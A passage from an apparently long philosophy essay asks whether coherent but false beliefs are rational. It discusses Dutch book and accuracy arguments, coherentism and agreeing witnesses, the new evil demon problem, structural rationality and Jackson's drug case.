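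The driver in Edinburgh would need to know only one usable route to get to work on time every day. To reach any address almost as quickly as possible, he would need accurate knowledge of the streets and how long each takes to drive. To keep doing so whichever streets the city closed, he would also need to know how each closure affects traffic elsewhere. Before the steps went in at Greenside Lane, his satnav's map was correct, so it could have guided him to any address almost as quickly as possible.

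## Whether coherence without truth is rational

An agent whose plans fail because its model is wrong may still have reasoned well. The driver in Greenside Lane ended up on a flight of steps, but his beliefs and actions were consistent with each other. Philosophers disagree about the value of such coherence. Some argue that it protects an agent from sure losses or from avoidable inaccuracy. Others hold that it justifies beliefs, or that it is part of rationality even if it brings no benefit.

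Alex Worsnip notes in *Coherence* that philosophers use the word "coherence" in a "bewildering variety of ways". In probability theory, an agent is coherent if its credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, obey the laws of probability. For example, its credences in a claim and in the claim's denial must add up to 1.

### Bets that are sure to lose

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She is willing to pay 0.60 each for two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends 1.20 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

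The Dutch book argument generalises from this case:

1. An agent with credence $c$ in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, at price $c$, a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true.
2. An agent who should accept each of several bets separately should accept them all together.
3. If an agent's credences break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.
4. It is irrational to have credences that commit one to a sure loss.
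5. Therefore, a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability.

Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing, in *Truth and Probability*, that a person with incoherent degrees of belief could accept bets that guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a long debate about what he meant to show by this. The existence of such bets is a theorem, but critics have attacked all the other premises of the Dutch book argument.

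Wolfgang Schwarz points out that buying a bet can change whether the claim is true. A woman may be almost certain that she won't gamble today, but she would be foolish to pay 0.95 for a bet on it, because buying the bet is gambling. One bet can also affect whether another is worth buying. Once Ann has bought the rain ticket, she can see that adding the other ticket would guarantee a loss. If she cares about her total winnings, it isn't clear why she should buy it just because she would have bought it on its own.

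James Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, raises a different objection, taken from Ralph Kennedy, Charles Chihara and Roger Rosenkrantz. A sure loss is a practical reason to change one's credences, but it doesn't show that they represent the world badly. Brian Skyrms had answered that the loss only illustrates a deeper fault, which is that Ann puts different values on the same thing. She would pay 1.20 for the two tickets together, although she knows that they are worth exactly 1. Joyce agrees that this is the best reading of the argument, but he replies that the inconsistency is in Ann's preferences, which leaves unexplained what is wrong with her beliefs.

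David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains. Suppose a bettor has the counting machine's two-coin model and starts with even odds. Bayes' rule requires a credence of 0.75 in coin A after a single $+1$, but she plans to move only to 0.60. Before the toss, a bookmaker sells her two tickets at prices that she considers fair:

- For 0.75, she gets a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is A. He will refund the price if the toss gives $-1$.
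- For 0.075, she gets a ticket that pays 0.15 if the toss gives $+1$.

If the toss gives $-1$, she gets her refund and loses 0.075. If it gives $+1$, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for 0.60, which is now her fair price. She loses 0.15 on that ticket, but the other ticket pays her 0.15, so she again loses the 0.075 she paid for the other ticket. Nobody has to find out which coin it was, and the inputs need not come from a coin.

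A bettor who follows Bayes' rule is safe from this trick, however false her model is, but she can lose money in other ways. The betting machine updates perfectly and still loses 1.20 on every bet it makes in the alternating world. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against Ann knowing only her credences, but to profit from a coherent agent with a false model, he has to know something about the world that the agent doesn't.

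The argument rests on judging credences by the actions they lead to. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that such reasoning fails, and that the same objections apply to the money pump argument, according to which a person with circular preferences will pay to trade in circles. If we judged credences only by their results, coherent ones would often do worse. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in dry weather is coherent, but if she pays 0.99 for a rain ticket and it stays dry, she loses nearly five times as much as Ann.

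### Avoidable inaccuracy

Joyce wanted an argument that didn't depend on money. He compares a credence to an estimate. A person who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get is either right or wrong, but an estimate is better the closer it comes, even if it is never exactly right. A credence, in his view, is an estimate of a truth value, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. His argument then runs as follows:

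1. A rational person tries to make her credences as accurate, in this sense, as she can.
2. Every reasonable measure of inaccuracy satisfies six conditions.
3. For any incoherent credences and any such measure, some coherent credences are more accurate whatever the truth is.
4. It is irrational to keep credences when others are sure to be more accurate.
5. Therefore, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability.

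Some of the six conditions are hard to dispute. For example, moving one credence closer to the truth, while leaving the rest alone, must reduce inaccuracy. Two others concern compromises between two equally inaccurate sets of credences. One requires the halfway compromise to be more accurate than either set. The other requires a compromise that leans towards one set to be exactly as accurate as a compromise that leans equally far towards the other.

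The sum of squared errors meets all six conditions. If it rains, Ann's two credences of 0.6 have errors of 0.4 and 0.6, so her score is $0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$. Her score is the same if it stays dry.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |

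We can see why Ann's score is improvable by plotting her credences as the point $(0.6, 0.6)$. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from $(1, 0)$, which is the truth if it rains, to $(0, 1)$, which is the truth if it stays dry. The nearest point on that line is $(0.5, 0.5)$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from Ann's point to either end equals her squared distance from the line plus the squared distance from the nearest point to that end. Moving to the line therefore improves her score by the same amount in any weather. For credences $p$ and $q$, that amount is

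$$\frac{(p + q - 1)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.02 for Ann and zero for anyone who is already coherent.

Joyce's argument depends heavily on the choice of measure. If we add up the plain errors instead of their squares, Ann scores 1.0 whether or not it rains, and so does someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. For any pair of credences, the score for rain and the score for dry weather then add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases, and incoherence carries no penalty in accuracy.

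Joyce's conditions about compromises exclude plain error as a measure of inaccuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers now usually assume that the measure is strictly proper, meaning that a coherent person always expects her own credences to be the most accurate. Plain error is not strictly proper. A woman with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects an error of 0.48 from that credence and only 0.40 from a credence of 1, so she would have a reason to become certain without any new evidence.

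Joyce also rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy. Suppose two of four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half the claims are true. Someone who gives both true claims a credence of 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is closer to the truth about every claim but slightly worse calibrated, because the one claim she gives 0.1 is false. So even if Dawid's coherent forecaster were right to be certain of his calibration, his forecasts could still be inaccurate.

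Another objection is that we want more from credences than accuracy. *Accuracy and Evidence* (Pettigrew, 2013) considers several ways to add the goal of matching one's evidence, such as treating it as a limit on which credences a person may choose. The two goals can seem to conflict. In one of Joyce's examples, a person has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial, and would be more accurate with 0.7 and 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. Suppose she knows that the claim has a 0.6 chance of being true. The coherent credences that are sure to be more accurate than hers all give the claim between about 0.68 and 0.71, so she can adopt them only by going against what she knows. One can reply that her evidence also implies a 0.4 chance for the denial, so her credence of 0.2 was already wrong. But ignoring her evidence is a different fault from incoherence.

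Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that incoherent credences always have a coherent replacement that is sure to be more accurate. Other coherent credences can be much less accurate than either, such as a credence of 0.99 in rain on a dry day. In the alternating world, the counting machine gives $+1$ a probability of 0.5 in state 0 and 0.625 in state 1, so its average squared error is 0.64. A forecaster with Ann's habit, who always gives 0.6 to $+1$ and 0.6 to $-1$, would break the laws of probability at every step but be more accurate than the machine, with an average squared error of 0.52.

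### Beliefs that support one another

A person's credences can obey the laws of probability even if they are unrelated to each other. Coherentists about justification require more than this. They hold that beliefs cohere if they support one another, and that a person is justified in holding a belief because it belongs to a coherent system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, gives the example of believing that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these beliefs follows logically from the others, but each is more probable if the others are true.

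Coherentism is a response to an old problem. If Lucy believes she will pass an exam because she has prepared well, we can ask why she believes she has prepared well, and so on without end. Foundationalists say the questions stop at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as those about what one plainly sees. Coherentists say we should assess the whole system of beliefs at once.

The isolation objection is that a system of beliefs can be coherent without any contact with the world. A related objection is that every coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. The counting machine illustrates both problems, because its many consistent interpretations disagree about what will happen next and the consistency equation does not favour the correct ones.

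Laurence BonJour answered the isolation objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Some beliefs occur to us without our inferring or choosing them, as when a person looks up and finds herself believing that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour called such beliefs "cognitively spontaneous", and held that a system of beliefs is justified only if it treats many kinds of them as reliable. The world can then cause new beliefs that conflict with the system at any time. If the system still stays coherent over a long period, he argued, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

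BonJour's requirement excludes some of the agents discussed so far. The agent that is in an office but believes it lives in the Game of Life can keep its beliefs consistent only by dismissing most of its sensor readings as errors, so it doesn't treat its observations as reliable. The overconfident manager is harder to exclude. In the long run her beliefs are stable and fit every output figure, but she is wrong about her own skill and her team. BonJour claimed only that long-run coherence makes truth likely, so one such case doesn't refute him. But it does show that coherence can have an explanation other than truth, since her beliefs cohere because she has settled on the one level of delegation at which her errors cancel out.

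Davidson went further than BonJour and argued that most beliefs in any coherent set must be true, though his argument relies on what interpreting a speaker requires. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism in his later work.

### What agreement between witnesses proves

Coherentists often use the example of witnesses who agree. C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to invent the same lie. But he insisted that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. BonJour thought Lewis's example showed that agreement between independent witnesses was enough without this initial credibility.

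Given the usual definitions, Lewis was right about this, as Michael Huemer proved in 1997 and Olsson proved more generally in 2002. Suppose there is a 10% chance that John committed the robbery, and two witnesses independently name him. Each report multiplies the odds of his guilt by the probability that the witness would name him if he were guilty, divided by the same probability if he were innocent. If the reports are worthless, this ratio is 1, so the chance that he is guilty stays at 10% however many witnesses name him.

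| Chance of naming John if guilty | Chance of naming John if innocent | Probability of guilt after one report | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Some philosophers have tried to rescue BonJour's position by changing the definitions. Huemer later proposed that a report lacks credibility if it proves nothing when the other witness doesn't confirm it. On that definition, and with a different account of independence, agreement can raise the probability. Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that the theorems matter less to the theory of knowledge than people suppose. According to the encyclopedia entry, such proposals avoid the contradiction but abandon definitions that have worked well throughout probability theory.

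### Whether more coherence makes truth likelier

A more modest coherentist could accept that each report needs some credibility and still claim that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield questioned this in 1994. In a simplified version of their example, two reports, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, fit together badly until a third person reports that Tweety is a penguin. The larger set is more coherent, but the three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone.

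Luc Bovens and Olsson found a flaw in this reasoning. We should ask how probable the claims are given that people have reported them, not how probable they are in the abstract. The report about the penguin may make us trust the other two reports, so the larger set can be more probable given all three reports than the smaller set was given only two.

However, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the modest claim fails even after this correction. They showed that which of two sets of reports is more likely to be true can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. We can construct a simple case of this kind. Suppose that three independent witnesses each report a different clue, and compare two stories:

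- In story 1, there is a 10% chance that all three clues are true, a 10% chance that exactly two are, and an 80% chance that none is.
- In story 2, there is a 10% chance that all three are true, and a 90% chance that exactly one is.

One common measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives story 1 a score of 0.5 and story 2 a score of 0.1. The probability that a whole story is true, once all three witnesses have given their reports, is:

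| How often a witness reports a false clue, compared with a true one | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| One twentieth as often | 0.951 | 0.978 |

The more coherent story is more likely to be true when the witnesses are poor, but less likely when they are good. A good witness rarely reports a false clue, so the main danger is that exactly one clue is false, which can happen only in story 1. Any other measure based on the probabilities of the clues would have to rank the stories the same way for all witnesses, so it would be wrong for at least one kind of witness.

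Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005) for two witnesses who give identical reports. In his version, we don't know how reliable the witnesses are, and their agreement may itself make us trust them more. If a measure of coherence gives different scores to different pairs of identical reports, a higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth.

These theorems show only that higher coherence does not guarantee higher probability. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the two usually did go together, for almost every measure of coherence that philosophers have seriously proposed. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) continues the search for better measures. Olsson thinks that coherence is most useful when it is missing, because a person whose beliefs clash has a good reason to look for a mistake. For example, a colleague of the overconfident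 manager might look for one on noticing that her estimate of the team changes whenever she delegates differently.

### The deceived duplicate

An agent that reasons well may be justified in its beliefs even if its picture of the world is thoroughly false and coherence doesn't make truth likely. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen presented a case for this in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983). In their example, a duplicate of you has the same experiences and memories and reasons in the same way, but a deceiving demon causes all her experiences. When you each believe that there is a table in front of you, she is wrong but seems just as justified as you are.

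Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem, after the demon Descartes used to ask how we can know that no one is deceiving us. The new problem is for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Vision is such a process for you but not for your deceived duplicate, so a simple reliabilist has to say that only your visual beliefs are justified.

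Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is inside the mind, such as experiences and beliefs, and they take the case as support for their view. Cohen strengthened the case by comparing two victims of the demon, one who weighs her experiences carefully and another who believes whatever she would like to be true. Both use unreliable methods, but the careful victim is doing something right that the other is not.

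Reliabilists have offered several answers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* lists:

- Some simply deny that the duplicate is justified. They have to explain why most people think otherwise.
- Alvin Goldman at one time proposed to judge a process by how reliable it would be in "normal worlds", which are worlds that fit our general beliefs about our own. Vision is reliable in those, so the duplicate's beliefs pass. But this makes her justification depend on what we happen to believe.
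- Goldman later distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which a person has if her process is unreliable through no fault of hers and she can't tell. The duplicate has only the weak kind.
- Others judge a process by its reliability in the believer's home world, the environment that gave her beliefs their content. This works well for someone whom the demon captured last night. It is less clear what it implies for someone who has never lived anywhere else.

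The distinction between two kinds of justification fits the case of the driver in Greenside Lane. He had no reason to distrust his map until he saw the steps, so we can excuse his belief that the lane was open without calling the map a good source. *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* makes this kind of compromise look less attractive, because it describes the intuition as a judgement that the duplicate has all the same justified beliefs as we do, and not only an excuse.

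*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that radically different things can serve as evidence. If so, you and your deceived duplicate could have the same justification for believing there is a table, even though your evidence is the table you see and hers is her experience of seeming to see one.

The demon case supports coherence less than it may appear to. The duplicate has coherent beliefs, but she also has a lifetime of experience that would lead any sensible person to believe in tables. By contrast, an agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is nearly sure that any departure from its policy leads to hell. Its beliefs are coherent and may be just as false as hers, but nothing in its experience supported them. Few people would say it is as justified as we are.

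### Fitting together and fitting the reasons

Philosophers now call this the difference between structural and substantive rationality. Jonathan Way (2022) explains in a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* that a person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together properly, and substantively rational if she responds correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what her evidence supports. In an example of structural irrationality from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, a man intends to shop for groceries today and believes that he must get on his bike now to do so, but doesn't intend to get on his bike.

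The consistency that Virgo and colleagues define is a structural requirement because it concerns only how one belief follows another. The agent with the dogmatic prior meets this requirement and chooses the best action given its beliefs, so its fault is substantive.

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that structural rationality matters in itself. Suppose a man believes, on no good evidence, that his horoscope is always right, and today it predicts that he will receive a large sum of money. He doesn't expect any money, so his beliefs clash. He could remove the clash by expecting the money or by giving up his trust in horoscopes. Either change would make his beliefs coherent, but his evidence supports only the second. Once he has done what his evidence supports, a separate demand for coherence would require nothing more of him. Kolodny also explained why the demand can seem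 to have force. As long as the man trusts his horoscope, it will seem to him that he has a good reason to expect the money, even though he doesn't.

Worsnip defends structural rationality in *Fitting Things Together* (2021). In his account, attitudes are incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who held them all with full awareness would tend to give one up. In a review of the book, Kurt Sylvan (2024) lists among its main claims that structural rationality is genuine and does not reduce to substantive rationality. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend the same "dualism" against the slogan that rationality is just responding to reasons.

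Worsnip had argued in an earlier paper that someone who follows her evidence perfectly can still be incoherent. For example, a pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel, then receives a false but credible warning that the cabin is short of oxygen and that her calculations are probably worthless. Her instruments still support the belief that she has enough fuel, but the warning supports the belief that her evidence doesn't show this. If she believes both, she thinks "there is enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that", which is incoherent. Critics can reply that the warning also weakens her evidence about the fuel, and that following the evidence would therefore not make her incoherent.

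Worsnip thinks coherence matters because it gives us reasons about how to deliberate. The man with the horoscope should stop treating "the horoscope is always right, but I won't get any money" as an option, and choose among what remains. This is a smaller role for coherence than Ramsey's followers hoped for. It answers Kolodny's charge that coherence has no role, but the man still needs evidence to choose between the coherent options.

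Attitudes may also need to do more than avoid conflict to count as coherent. Risberg and Fogal object in *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025) that most recent theories can't distinguish attitudes that support each other from unrelated ones. A person who believes that copper conducts electricity and that Lisbon is in Portugal isn't incoherent, but neither belief supports the other. Similarly, the doorstop's single belief is consistent only because it never has to change.

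### What Jill ought to do

The same division appears in ethics, where philosophers ask whether people ought to do what is actually best or what is best as far as they can tell. Their standard example is a case Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Mason quotes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. *Moral Decision Guides* traces this type of case back to Donald Regan.

In a common version, a doctor called Jill has a patient, John, with an unpleasant but harmless skin disease. Drug B would partially cure him. Drug A would cure him completely and drug C would kill him, but Jill cannot tell from her evidence which of these two is the cure and which is fatal.

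Let a complete cure be worth 10, a partial cure 8 and death −100. On Jill's evidence, A and C are each worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$, so B is by far the best choice. Almost everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would give B. Yet Jill knows that B isn't in fact the best drug. So if she gives B, she can't be trying to do what is objectively best, because B is the only drug that aim would rule out.

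Some philosophers conclude that Jill ought to give B, and that what one ought to do depends on the evidence. Objectivists such as Peter Graham hold that she ought to give A, although she can't know this. Graham accepts that a conscientious doctor would choose B, but says she would do so to avoid the much graver wrong of killing her patient. Many others say that "ought" has an objective sense, in which Jill ought to give A, and a subjective sense, in which she ought to give B.

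Another standard is whether an agent's choice is optimal according to its own model. Suppose another doctor has the same evidence as Jill, but a dream has made her 99% certain that C is the cure. Under her model, C has an expected value of $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 8.9$, which is more than the 8 she expects from B.

| Standard | Best drug | What happens to John |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | A | He recovers completely |
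| The evidence | B | He recovers partially |
| The dreamer's model | C | He dies |

The dreamer's credences are coherent, and she chooses the best action given them. Still, it is more plausible that she ought to give up her belief about C than that she ought to give C. If "ought" depended only on a person's actual beliefs, giving C would be right, and any doctor could make a treatment right by being sure enough of it. If she had dreamed about A instead, she would have cured John completely and done better than Jill, but she would have reasoned just as badly.

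This criticism holds only if the evidence supports some models over others regardless of a person's prior. A strict subjective Bayesian would deny that and say that the dreamer has an unusual prior, her evidence does not contradict it, and there is no neutral position from which to call it unreasonable. He can say that he disagrees with her and that John will probably die, but not that she is irrational. Kadane similarly called coherence a very mild requirement. Anyone who finds this view too permissive needs an account of which priors are reasonable, which coherence can't provide.

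For agents with limited memory, it also matters what we count as their evidence. The full record of 100 tosses of a fair coin can be strong evidence against both of the counting machine's coins, but the machine keeps only the count. A count of 4 could also have come from four inputs of $+1$ in a row. The machine's near certainty about coin A is unreasonable given everything it received, but much easier to defend if its evidence is only the count. In that case, the fault is in the design, which discarded the rest of the record.
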